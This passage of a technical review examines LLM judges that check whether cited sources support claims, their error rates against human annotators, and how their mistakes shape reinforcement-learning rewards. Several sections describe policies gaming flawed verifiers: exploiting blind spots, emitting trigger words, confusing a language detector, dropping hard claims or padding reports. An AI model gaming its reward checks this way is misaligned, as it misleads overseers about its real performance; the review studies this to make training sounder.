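TPR = r × p / [r × p + (1 − r) × q]

FPR = r × (1 − p) / [r × (1 − p) + (1 − r) × (1 − q)]

#### When a sample contains no errors

The judge may still make false positives even though its estimated FPR is zero. If a share e of the accepted claims were unsupported, the chance that a sample of 30 accepted claims included none of them would be (1 − e)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when e is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence up to about a tenth of the accepted claims could be unsupported. For any sample without errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of claims checked.

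In the clinical dataset, 9.5% of the accepted claims is 371 claims, so the FPR could be as high as 371 / (371 + 2,743), or 12%.

The limit can be far higher when the judge accepts nearly everything. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) studied Gemini 2.5 Pro as a search system that cites YouTube videos. They had three judges check 11,943 claims, each against the cited video's transcript, title, description and upload date. One annotator labelled 102 claims and another labelled 101. Each sample contained roughly equal numbers of claims that one of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had accepted and rejected, although that judge rejected only about 4.7% of the full dataset.

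The second annotator agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 95% of the claims and found no unsupported claims among the 50 that Gemini had accepted. The table compares this result with the first clinical annotator's. The limits assume that claims were sampled at random within each verdict and that the estimates for rejected claims are exact.

| | Clinical claims | Video claims |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | deepseek-v4-flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
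| Share of all claims accepted | 55% | 95% |
| Unsupported among accepted claims checked | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Supported among rejected claims checked | 4 of 40 | 5 of 51 |
| TPR in the sample | 88% | 91% |
| TPR after reweighting | 91% | 99.5% |
| Estimated FPR | 0% | 0% |
| Upper limit on unsupported share of accepted claims | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Upper limit on FPR | 12% | 57% |

The video sample is larger and also contains no false positives, but it is compatible with an FPR as high as 57%. The judge rejected so few claims that even a small error rate among the claims it accepted could mean it missed more unsupported claims than it caught. Annotators would have to check about 600 accepted claims without finding an error to bring the upper limit down to 10%. Labels for rejected claims help much less, so labeling equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims uses annotators' time poorly here.

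The same sampling favors Gemini 3 Flash over the other two judges, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2. An unsupported claim had a good chance of entering the sample if Gemini 3 Flash caught it, but very little if Gemini 3 Flash missed it. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement with both annotators, at 90% and 95%, but the sampling would explain part of that lead.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Studies differ in what they count as a failure. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade 761,495 citations from ten search-augmented models on a five-level scale, and counted only the two lowest levels, "misattributed" and "fabricated", as failures. It did not count claims that drop a critical qualifier ("amplified") or claims that reverse the source or state a hedged finding as certain ("contradicted"). Applying the strict cut to the same grades would treat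 both kinds as unsupported and give a failure rate above the paper's 30.6%.

Three annotators labelled 200 of these citations, and the judge's kappa with their majority vote was 0.858. This is almost identical to the kappa between deepseek-v4-flash and the first clinical annotator, but that kappa was for three levels of support, while this one is for five levels of distortion. Merging levels can change kappa without changing any verdict. In *LegalCiteTrust*, an audit of citations in Chinese legal research reports, the kappa between a judge and an expert was 0.82 for exact labels and 0.87 for the scores derived from them. Some labels, including "consistent" and "minor omission", share a score (*LegalCiteTrust*, 2026).

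*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in research reports to the component that introduced them, in addition to checking whether sources support claims. The procedure uses GPT-5 mini to find passages that support a sentence, identify their citations and test whether the cited passages entail the sentence. It then assigns one of six labels, such as "hallucination", "uncited" or "insufficient citations". Two annotators labelled each of 50 sentences, and a third settled their disagreements. The procedure matched the final label for 76% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.71.

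Confusing "uncited" with "insufficient citations" counts as an error in that comparison, even though both mean the citations fail. Agreement on a two-way verdict would be at least 76% and probably higher. The prompt for finding passages requires support for every factual claim, but under the entailment prompt, a statement counts as fully supported if the documents support "most information" in it.

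Class balance also affects agreement rates. A program that accepted every claim would agree with the second video annotator on 54% of the balanced sample, but on about 96% of the full dataset after reweighting. The gap between 69% of 80 claims and 76% of 50 claims would be small enough to be sampling error even if the tasks had been the same.

| Study | Judge | Claims labelled by people | Decision compared | Agreement |
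|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | full support or not | 69% |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | three judges | 102 and 101 | supported or not | 80–90% and 90–95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | deepseek-v4-flash | 70 | three levels of support | 91% and 89% |
| Seo, Jeong and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 200 | five levels of fidelity | kappa 0.858 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 | six kinds of outcome | 76% |

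#### What the annotators saw

People's labels are less independent if they see the judge's answer first. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read an LLM judge's scores and reasoning for 254 criteria on the quality of research reports, and marked each as reasonable or unreasonable. They chose "reasonable" 97.5% of the time. However, the criteria did not test citation support, and approving an explanation is easier than reaching the same verdict without it. The clinical annotators, by contrast, labelled their claims without seeing the judge's answers.

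Agreement between the judge and the annotators also doesn't show that a claim was matched with the right source. For models from OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo, Jeong and colleagues treat up to two sentences before each citation marker as the claim, whereas Anthropic's and Google's systems return the cited passage directly. If a source supports only the second of two sentences, the judge and the annotators can agree that it doesn't support the whole claim, even though the model may have cited it for that sentence alone. The method could therefore make some providers look worse than others even if the judge makes no errors.

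In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) apply a citation to all the preceding uncited sentences in a passage. Their judge passes a claim if the source supports it or is consistent with it, and fails it if the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain. Among frontier models, 39% to 77% of claims passed. The team calibrated the judge by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. Such a review can improve a prompt, but it does not by itself provide a true positive rate or a false positive rate.

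The results do allow a rough check of the judge's error rates. If a judge's TPR is higher than its FPR, the share of claims it accepts lies between the two. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the pass rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the judge's error rates stayed the same throughout, its FPR was at most about 17% and its TPR at least about 80%. But those rates may have changed with the length and difficulty of the reports. If the TPR fell, that would account for some of the decline that Onweller and colleagues attribute to the models.

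### Lenient and strict judges

Some judges find support more often than people do, and others less often. The table counts both kinds of disagreement under the strict cutoff, for studies that give enough detail to separate them.

| Judge and annotator | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scientific reports | about 21 | about 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, first video annotator | 14 | 6 |
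| Grok 4.1 Fast, second video annotator | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, first video annotator | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2, second video annotator | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, second video annotator | 0 | 5 |
| deepseek-v4-flash, first clinical annotator | 0 | 4 |
| deepseek-v4-flash, second clinical annotator | 0 | 6 |

The bottom three rows make the judges look stricter than they are, because claims those judges rejected make up at least half of the sample. After reweighting, false negatives are only about 0.5% of all video claims for Gemini 3 Flash, too few to call it strict. For deepseek-v4-flash, they are still 6% to 7% of the clinical claims.

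The video study offers the best test of what causes the difference, since all three judges received the same claims, evidence and prompt. GPT-5.2 rejected two to three times as many claims as the others. Most of its rejections carried the label "overstated", which the prompt defines as exaggerating certainty or scope, for instance by changing "some" to "all" or "might" to "is". Removing that label from the published breakdown almost closes the gap:

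| Judge | General claims rejected | Without "overstated" | Economic claims rejected | Without "overstated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% |

The judges therefore differ mainly in how much exaggeration they accept, and very little in how often they find details missing or contradicted. The prompt allows this difference because it also requires the judge to accept a claim that accurately summarizes the video's topic, action or prediction, and a slightly exaggerated summary can fit both instructions.

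GPT-5.2 is often too strict by the annotators' standard. It rejected at least 14% of all the video claims, so it rejected at least 10% of those that Gemini 3 Flash accepted. The second annotator found all 50 of the Gemini-accepted claims in the sample supported, so probably at most about 6% of such claims in the full dataset are unsupported. At least 40% of GPT-5.2's rejections of claims that Gemini accepted would then be false negatives. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello likewise attribute the 12 false negatives against the first annotator to borderline cases that the annotator was willing to accept.

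Under AIS, however, changing even a small detail makes a claim unsupported, so some of those annotators' labels may be lenient. One claim was that a nail disorder becomes less severe with each finger away from the thumb, but in the transcript the changes become less frequent. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 rejected the claim, and Grok 4.1 Fast accepted it. The two annotators agreed on only 43 of the 49 claims they both labelled, so the differences between judges are not much larger than those between people.

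Verifiers also reject some claims because they haven't seen the supporting evidence. When Gemini 3 Flash received the videos for a balanced sample of 997 claims, it accepted about 125 more than it had from text alone, equivalent to a quarter of the claims it had rejected. On-screen graphics and demonstrations can support a claim that the transcript does not.

Models from the same family can differ in strictness. Grok 4.1 Fast was one of the lenient judges on videos, but Grok 4.3 was the strictest of three judges on the clinical claims. It found full support for 43% of the 7,049 claims, compared with 53% for GPT-5 mini and 55% for deepseek-v4-flash. The two annotators' labels, after reweighting, give a share of 61% to 63%, so all three judges appear stricter than people on this material.

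The leniency of Gemini 2.5 Flash on scientific reports is harder to explain. It may have missed small gaps because it had to extract and judge all the claims in a section at once, while the clinical and video judges considered one claim at a time. The researchers who labelled claims also had unusually firm instructions to require support for every aspect. When Hwang and colleagues reran the benchmark with other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the agreement between citation recall and experts' overall preferences stayed between 40% and 44%. This hints that the choice of model was not the main cause. However, experts' preferences depend on much more than citations, and the other models did not judge the 80 claims the researchers had labelled.

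## What theory predicts when verdicts become rewards

When a verifier supplies the training rewards, theory can predict whether the policy will improve despite the verifier's mistakes, at least when those mistakes follow a simple pattern.

### Group-relative policy optimization

Most of the theory concerns group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning for language models. One round of training has four steps:

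1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, here 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program computes each answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, from the rewards in that group.
4. It then adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

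Suppose the verifier accepts six of the eight answers. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −1.73. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

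Only differences within a group count. A verifier that is equally generous to supported and unsupported claims therefore does not favor either.

### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does on average when the verifier makes mistakes. In the simplest case each answer is a single claim. Let p be the share of the policy's claims that are unsupported. The mean reward m and its standard deviation σ are then:

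m = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − J × p

σ = √[m × (1 − m)]

A supported claim earns TPR on average and an unsupported one earns FPR, so their expected advantages are:

supported: (TPR − m) / σ = J × p / σ

unsupported: (FPR − m) / σ = −J × (1 − p) / σ

The expected advantages of supported and unsupported claims differ by J / σ. With the TPR of 0.85 and FPR of 0.25 from the worked table, and half of the claims unsupported, m is 0.55 and σ is 0.50. The expected advantage is then +0.60 for supported claims and −0.60 for unsupported ones, a gap of 1.2. A perfect verifier would produce a gap of 2.

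Rad and colleagues then derive how fast the unsupported share changes when there is one kind of supported claim and one kind of unsupported claim:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, the unsupported share shrinks towards zero. If J is 0, the policy only drifts at random, and if J is below 0, training makes it steadily worse. As long as J is positive, a noisy verifier changes the rate of learning but not its final result, which explains the paper's title.

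Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. This is about right when half the claims are unsupported, but the delay grows as the policy improves. With the verifier above, learning is 1.7 times slower than with a perfect one when 50% of claims are unsupported, and 2.9 times slower when 5% are. Near the end of training, most rejections are mistakes, so most of the variation in the reward is noise. In the long run, the share of unsupported claims falls as 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a supported claim, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

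### Assumptions behind the result

The derivation needs several simplifications, and the first is the hardest to defend for attribution:

- The chance of acceptance depends only on whether the claim is supported. All unsupported claims have the same expected advantage, whatever they look like.
- The policy takes small steps and learns from answers it has just written.
- The policy already writes some supported claims. Training cannot reinforce what the policy never produces.
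- Averages describe the process well. Real groups are small and add random fluctuations, which shrink in proportion to the square root of the group's size.
- Nothing holds the policy near its starting point. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the policy then settles at some intermediate share of unsupported claims. That share is below the original one if J is positive and above it if J is negative.
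- Each prompt is a separate problem, although a real model uses the same parameters for all of them.

The TPR and FPR may change during training, in which case the equation gives only the current direction.

J also does not measure how mistakes cluster within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, consider a fault that inverts every reward in a group with probability e. This fault multiplies the expected advantages by 1 − 2e, which is also J when both error rates equal e. Inverting rewards individually with the same probability gives the same expected rewards but not necessarily the same expected advantages, because the program divides by the standard deviation of each group's actual rewards. A policy can therefore learn at different speeds from two verifiers with identical error rates.

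A developer who knows the error rates can correct the updates for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proposes such a correction, but it also assumes that J is positive and that mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct.

### Benchmark scores as values of J

J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so published balanced accuracies can be converted directly to J. Godbole and Jia report a balanced accuracy of about 77% for MiniCheck 7B across LLM-AggreFact, which gives a J of about 0.54. GPT-4-turbo's TPR and TNR on ExpertQA give a J of 0.68 + 0.53 − 1 = 0.21.

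Both J values are well above zero, as they are for these two verifiers on all 14 datasets. The simple theory therefore predicts that training with either verifier would reduce unsupported claims on every kind of text in the benchmark. Compared with a perfect verifier, training would take about twice as long at a J of 0.54 and five times as long at 0.21. Once only 5% of claims were unsupported, the ExpertQA rates would make learning about ten times slower. The true J is probably higher, since wrong human labels lower the measured value.

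This result is encouraging for anyone who can train longer, but it assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any unsupported claim.

### When the verifier misses one kind of claim

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic errors. A random error has the same probability for every claim with the same true label, so the TPR and FPR stay constant during training. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the answer, such as a keyword. The policy can learn to produce that property, which changes the error rates.

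A hypothetical example shows how a verifier can have a good J and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose the policy writes three kinds of claim, and the verifier has a blind spot for one of them:

| Kind of claim | Share at the start | Chance of acceptance | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70% | 85% | +0.32 |
| Ordinary unsupported | 25% | 25% | −0.99 |
| Unsupported, in the blind spot | 5% | 90% | +0.43 |

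The FPR over all unsupported claims is (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.90) / 0.30, or 36%, so J is 0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49. A developer who tested the verifier on these claims would conclude that it was good enough, even though a policy that maximizes its reward will end up writing only claims in the blind spot, because they receive more reward than supported ones.

How far it gets depends on the penalty for leaving the original model. The usual penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed. As Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, recall, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The same rule holds for average rewards. In the example, training therefore multiplies the ratio of blind-spot claims to supported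 claims by exp(0.05/β), with these results:

| Penalty β | Supported | Ordinary unsupported | In the blind spot | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 84% | 0% | 16% | 0.86 | −0.05 |
| 0.02 | 53% | 0% | 47% | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0% | 91% | 0.90 | −0.05 |

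Moderate optimization cuts the share of unsupported claims from 30% to about 10%. Further optimization reverses this and eventually leaves 91% of claims unsupported, while the average reward keeps rising. J averaged 0.49 over the original mix of claims, but it falls below zero during training because training removes the unsupported claims that the verifier can recognize. Egashira and colleagues likewise conclude that neither J nor the overall error rate predicts the outcome when errors are systematic.

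Blind-spot claims may not spread immediately. In Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO with a KL penalty on each step, the blind-spot share grows from the start. In their equation for plain GRPO, a common kind of claim also gains from its frequency, because the policy samples it and so reinforces it more often. Supported claims are 14 times as common as blind-spot claims at the start, so the blind-spot share first shrinks from 5% to about 1%. It recovers only when ordinary unsupported claims have nearly disappeared, and a short training run might end before then.

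#### Blind spots that extend across prompts

These equations treat each prompt separately. In a real model, prompts share parameters, so reinforcing a mistake on one prompt also affects its probability on others. Li, Pandey and Chen show that a mistake tends to become more likely with each prompt on which the verifier accepts it and less likely with each prompt on which the verifier rejects it. As a first approximation, the mistake spreads if the verifier accepts it at a higher rate than it accepts the policy's answers overall.

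A phrase that the verifier wrongly accepts on any topic is therefore more dangerous than a misreading of one source, even if both account for the same number of errors in a test. The threshold also rises during training. A mistake that passes on 80% of prompts could spread while the policy's pass rate is 70% and decline once the rate reaches 85%. This rule covers only one of several effects, and Li, Pandey and Chen warn that the others are about as large.

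The error studies contain no clear case of an attribution verifier with a blind spot this bad. Unsupported claims that copy their source's wording pass less often than typical supported claims. GPT-4o usually accepted claims that needed outside knowledge, but the labels on those claims were debatable. But training exposes a verifier to far more phrasings than any benchmark contains, so finding no blind spot on benchmarks is only weak evidence that none exists.

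#### Why the training record does not reveal the problem

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives when the reward rises while correctness falls, assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If a is the share of answers the verifier accepts and h is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then the share of correct answers is a × (1 − h). Correctness falls when the loss from a rising h outweighs the gain from a rising a. For example, if a rises from 80% to 82% while h rises from 10% to 14%, the share of correct answers falls from 72% to 70.5%.

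The process can also reinforce itself. Wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so, other things being equal, a larger share pushes the model more strongly towards producing wrong answers.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot detect any of this from the training record alone. The prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. A method that uses only this record therefore cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of correct ones. Such a guarantee requires outside information, such as human labels for some of the accepted claims.

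Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also point out that the averaged theory covers random errors, and that no equivalent theory exists yet for errors that a policy can exploit under GRPO. The three-kind example therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how fast it would work in a real model.

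### One reward for a report of 40 claims

A research report contains many claims, but GRPO usually gives the whole report one reward. When a report scores above its group's average, training reinforces its unsupported claims along with the supported ones. How the developer combines the verdicts on individual claims into one reward can matter as much as the verifier's accuracy.

#### All or nothing

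The strictest rule gives a reward of 1 only if the verifier accepts every claim. With a TPR of 0.85 and independent errors, a faultless report of 40 claims passes with probability 0.85⁴⁰, or 0.15%. If the policy wrote eight faultless reports, the verifier would reject all eight about 99% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The TPR would have to be 0.983 for a faultless report to pass half the time.

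Real mistakes tend to cluster, for instance when several claims cite the same long page, and this would raise the chance of a pass. Even with clustering, the rule also magnifies blind spots. A report of only blind-spot claims would pass with probability 0.90⁴⁰, or 1.5%. A five-point difference per claim thus becomes a tenfold advantage for a report with no supported claims.

An all-or-nothing reward is more practical when the check rarely raises a false alarm. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. If such a check wrongly flagged 1% of claims, 67% of faultless 40-claim reports would pass. But this standard is laxer than attribution, because claims that the documents don't mention also pass.

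#### Averaging the verdicts

The alternative is to reward the share of claims that the verifier accepts. For s supported and u unsupported claims, the expected reward is (s × TPR + u × FPR) / 40. Replacing one unsupported claim with a supported one raises the expected reward by J/40, which is 0.015 at a J of 0.60 and 0.005 at the ExpertQA value of 0.21.

This signal is small but always present. Chance errors give the average a standard deviation of about 0.06, four times the effect of one claim at a J of 0.60, so a single comparison between two reports is weak evidence about any one claim. Over many reports the errors cancel and the signal remains. Averaging also limits the benefit of a blind spot, since replacing a supported claim with a blind-spot claim adds only 0.05/40, or about 0.001. The reward still wrongly favors the blind-spot claim, but much less than under the all-or-nothing rule.

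*DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research agent with a reward of this type. An LLM judge scores each cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. The program combines this score with a citation precision score into an F1 score for each claim, then averages the F1 scores across claims. With partial credit, a policy gets half of the support score, rather than none, for a claim like the one about aspirin, whose source omits the starting week.

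#### Fewer and safer claims

A reward that averages verdicts across claims does not measure how much a report tells its reader. Suppose a report makes 40 claims, all of them supported, and the verifier accepts 95% of the 20 simple ones and 75% of the 20 that need several steps of reasoning. The expected reward is 0.85. Deleting the 20 difficult claims raises it to 0.95, even though this removes half the report's claims and corrects no errors. A policy could therefore learn to avoid the kinds of claims that verifiers wrongly reject, such as careful paraphrases and conclusions drawn from several passages.

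It could also raise the average by adding sentences that need no source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which adapts the DR Tulu reward, gives an uncited factual statement a support score of 0 if it needs a source, but gives full marks to transitions, summaries and other sentences that don't need one. If a report's 40 claims average 0.85, adding ten such sentences would raise the average to 0.88.

Developers counter the first tendency by adding terms to the reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) starts with F/(T + 1), where F is the number of claims that pass and T is the total. It adds a multiple of log(1 + F) to reward detail, and a bonus if another model prefers the answer to a reference answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the detail and relevance terms in a similar reward as protection against overly short answers.

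Rewarding detail creates the opposite incentive, to pad the report with claims that are easy to support. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that one reward, based on the numbers of supported and total claims, rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims in a biography. The reward included a relevance term, but that term contributed little.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead adds up the verdicts and subtracts a fixed penalty ε for each claim. With a verifier whose TPR is 0.85 and FPR is 0.25, a supported claim earns 0.85 − ε on average and an ordinary unsupported one earns 0.25 − ε. ε must therefore lie between the FPR and the TPR. Below 0.25, the policy gains by adding unsupported claims, and above 0.85 it does best by writing nothing. At ExpertQA's rates, the usable range narrows to between 0.47 and 0.68, a width equal to J. No value of ε removes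 a blind spot, because an unsupported claim that passes 90% of the time earns more than a supported one whatever the penalty.

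## Training runs with imperfect verifiers

Training runs can test two predictions of the theory. Random errors should slow learning but not reverse it as long as J is positive, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may reverse it even if J starts high. Most of the experiments use code or arithmetic because a program can determine whether an answer is right, which lets researchers compare a policy's reward with its real performance.

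### Random errors in code-writing tasks

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to write Python programs. They based the reward on unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its output, and added false positives and false negatives at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below, as the theory predicts.

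The claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged is harder to confirm, because these runs ended after two passes through the data. At a J of 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards.

The averaged equation for GRPO predicts this order when most answers are wrong. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.6 has the same J, 0.3, as one with a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.1. If 80% of answers are wrong, the gap in expected advantage between right and wrong answers is 0.63 for the lenient verifier and 0.82 for the strict one, so the policy learns faster from the strict one. If 80% are right, the two figures are reversed. For a policy whose claims are mostly supported already, random false positives may therefore slow learning less than random false negatives.

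To study the amount of noise in more detail, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they inverted every verdict for a group of answers with probability p, drawing again each time a problem came up. This gives a J of 1 − 2p.

Without noise, the policy's average reward on 90 validation problems was 0.890 late in training. It stayed within one point of that at noise rates of 5% to 20%, and was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. These estimates are rough, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and a single validation problem can change the average by about a point. Performance was clearly worse at 40% noise, where the share of problems solved at the first attempt peaked at 0.756, compared with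 0.814 without noise.

MiniCheck 7B's average J of 0.54 on LLM-AggreFact corresponds to inverting 23% of groups, and GPT-4-turbo's J of 0.21 on ExpertQA corresponds to inverting about 40%. But inverting whole groups is a milder error than misjudging single answers, because the intact groups outweigh the inverted ones, whereas an error on one answer distorts the comparison within its group. The table gives the final validation reward when 10% of verdicts are wrong.

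| What the experimenters inverted | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All verdicts for a group of answers | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's verdicts for a group of answers | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All verdicts on one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single verdicts | 0.852 | 0.864 |

An attribution verifier judges each answer separately, so its mistakes are more like those in the last two rows of the table, where the loss was two to five points. The size of that loss is uncertain because most of the noisy settings in the table were run only once or twice.

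Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but their design could not show which kind of error does more harm. For each group of answers, the program made two independent draws. One turned every pass into a fail, with a probability equal to the false-negative rate, and the other turned every fail into a pass, with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. Both changes together invert the rewards, while either one alone gives every answer the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With a false-negative rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the rewards stay correct in 63% of groups, are inverted in 3% and are identical in 34%. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages, so the policy receives the same signal either way, except for a small penalty for answers without a code block, which the noise did not change.

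### Language models as judges of code

In two further runs, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read the program and the tests and predicted whether each test would pass. The policy, Qwen3 8B, started at a true reward of 0.487. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then declined to 0.652.

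The small judge's scores kept rising while true performance fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. Past some point, further training raises the policy's score but makes it worse at the task. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, so a high TPR did not prevent over-optimization.

The small judge also had lower precision, meaning a larger share of what it accepted was wrong. This could have caused the decline or resulted from it, since precision falls whenever a policy writes fewer correct programs. Plesner and colleagues did not test both judges on the same answers, and they ran each judge only once. The rising curve also shows the judge's score on training problems, while the falling curve shows the true score on different problems, from the validation set.

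Gupta and Joshi's review describes cruder failures elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a judge that tended to accept answers with a generic opening, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In a separate experiment on math problems, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. The review also reports that one policy performed worse than before training when its judges were at most 81% accurate, and improved when they were at least 92% accurate.

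### Systematic errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with known flaws to find out which flaws do lasting harm. They trained two policies, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for 500 steps each on adding and subtracting a few decimal numbers. The problems were hard enough that the policies started at about 20% correct, and with clean rewards they reached about 90%. Since a program can compute every right answer, they could track the policy's true accuracy and the verifier's false positive rate throughout.

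| Verifier's flaw | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Delay, then much the same accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | Delay, while the policy learns to drop the mark |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau below the clean result |
| Accepts near misses on one side of the right answer only | Worse than the two-sided flaw, and sometimes collapse |
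| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little lasting damage. The verifier that rejected English initially rejected nearly every correct answer, but Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. These workarounds did not interfere with the task, and both models then improved at arithmetic. If a verifier rejected every correct answer in some subject area, the policy would have no workaround and could not learn that subject.

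False positives are worse because they leave the policy with nothing to learn from. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the FPR rose to almost 100% by about step 50, after which nearly every answer earned the full reward. The one-sided version started with a lower FPR because it covered only half the range, but the result was worse because it also taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

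The harm from a verifier flaw depends heavily on what else the policy does when it exploits the flaw. For the two keywords, Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% ("Certainly") and 0.6% ("python"), compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier. Each keyword also changed the rest of the policy's answer. With "Certainly", the policy wrote a friendly opening followed by mostly correct arithmetic, whereas with "python" it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output.

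To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues calculate what they call the conditional advantage: the average advantage, under a perfect verifier, of the answers that contain the trigger. They then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers:

- A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because rewarding it reinforced bad answers.
- A common phrase with a positive one led to a plateau.
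- A rare phrase with a positive one spread along with the correct answers it appeared in, and also led to a plateau.
- A rare phrase with a negative one died out before it could do harm.

For attribution, this suggests that an LLM judge's reliance on outside knowledge is more dangerous than an unusual blind spot. Policies already commonly write claims from memory, and this behavior's conditional advantage is probably negative because the cited source is less likely to support such claims. No experiment has yet tested this.

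### Apparent conflicts between studies

Some researchers conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, and others that noisy rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are consistent once you consider the kind of error. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards of 40% of math questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without noise. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) instead used the model's own wrong answers as answer keys. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by an average of 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

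The errors in Zhu and Kang's experiment more closely resemble those of an LLM judge that shares the policy's misreadings, since both reward mistakes the policy already tends to make. As in the label audits, some of the labels were wrong. Of the answers Zhu and Kang had selected as incorrect, 16.4% turned out to be correct.

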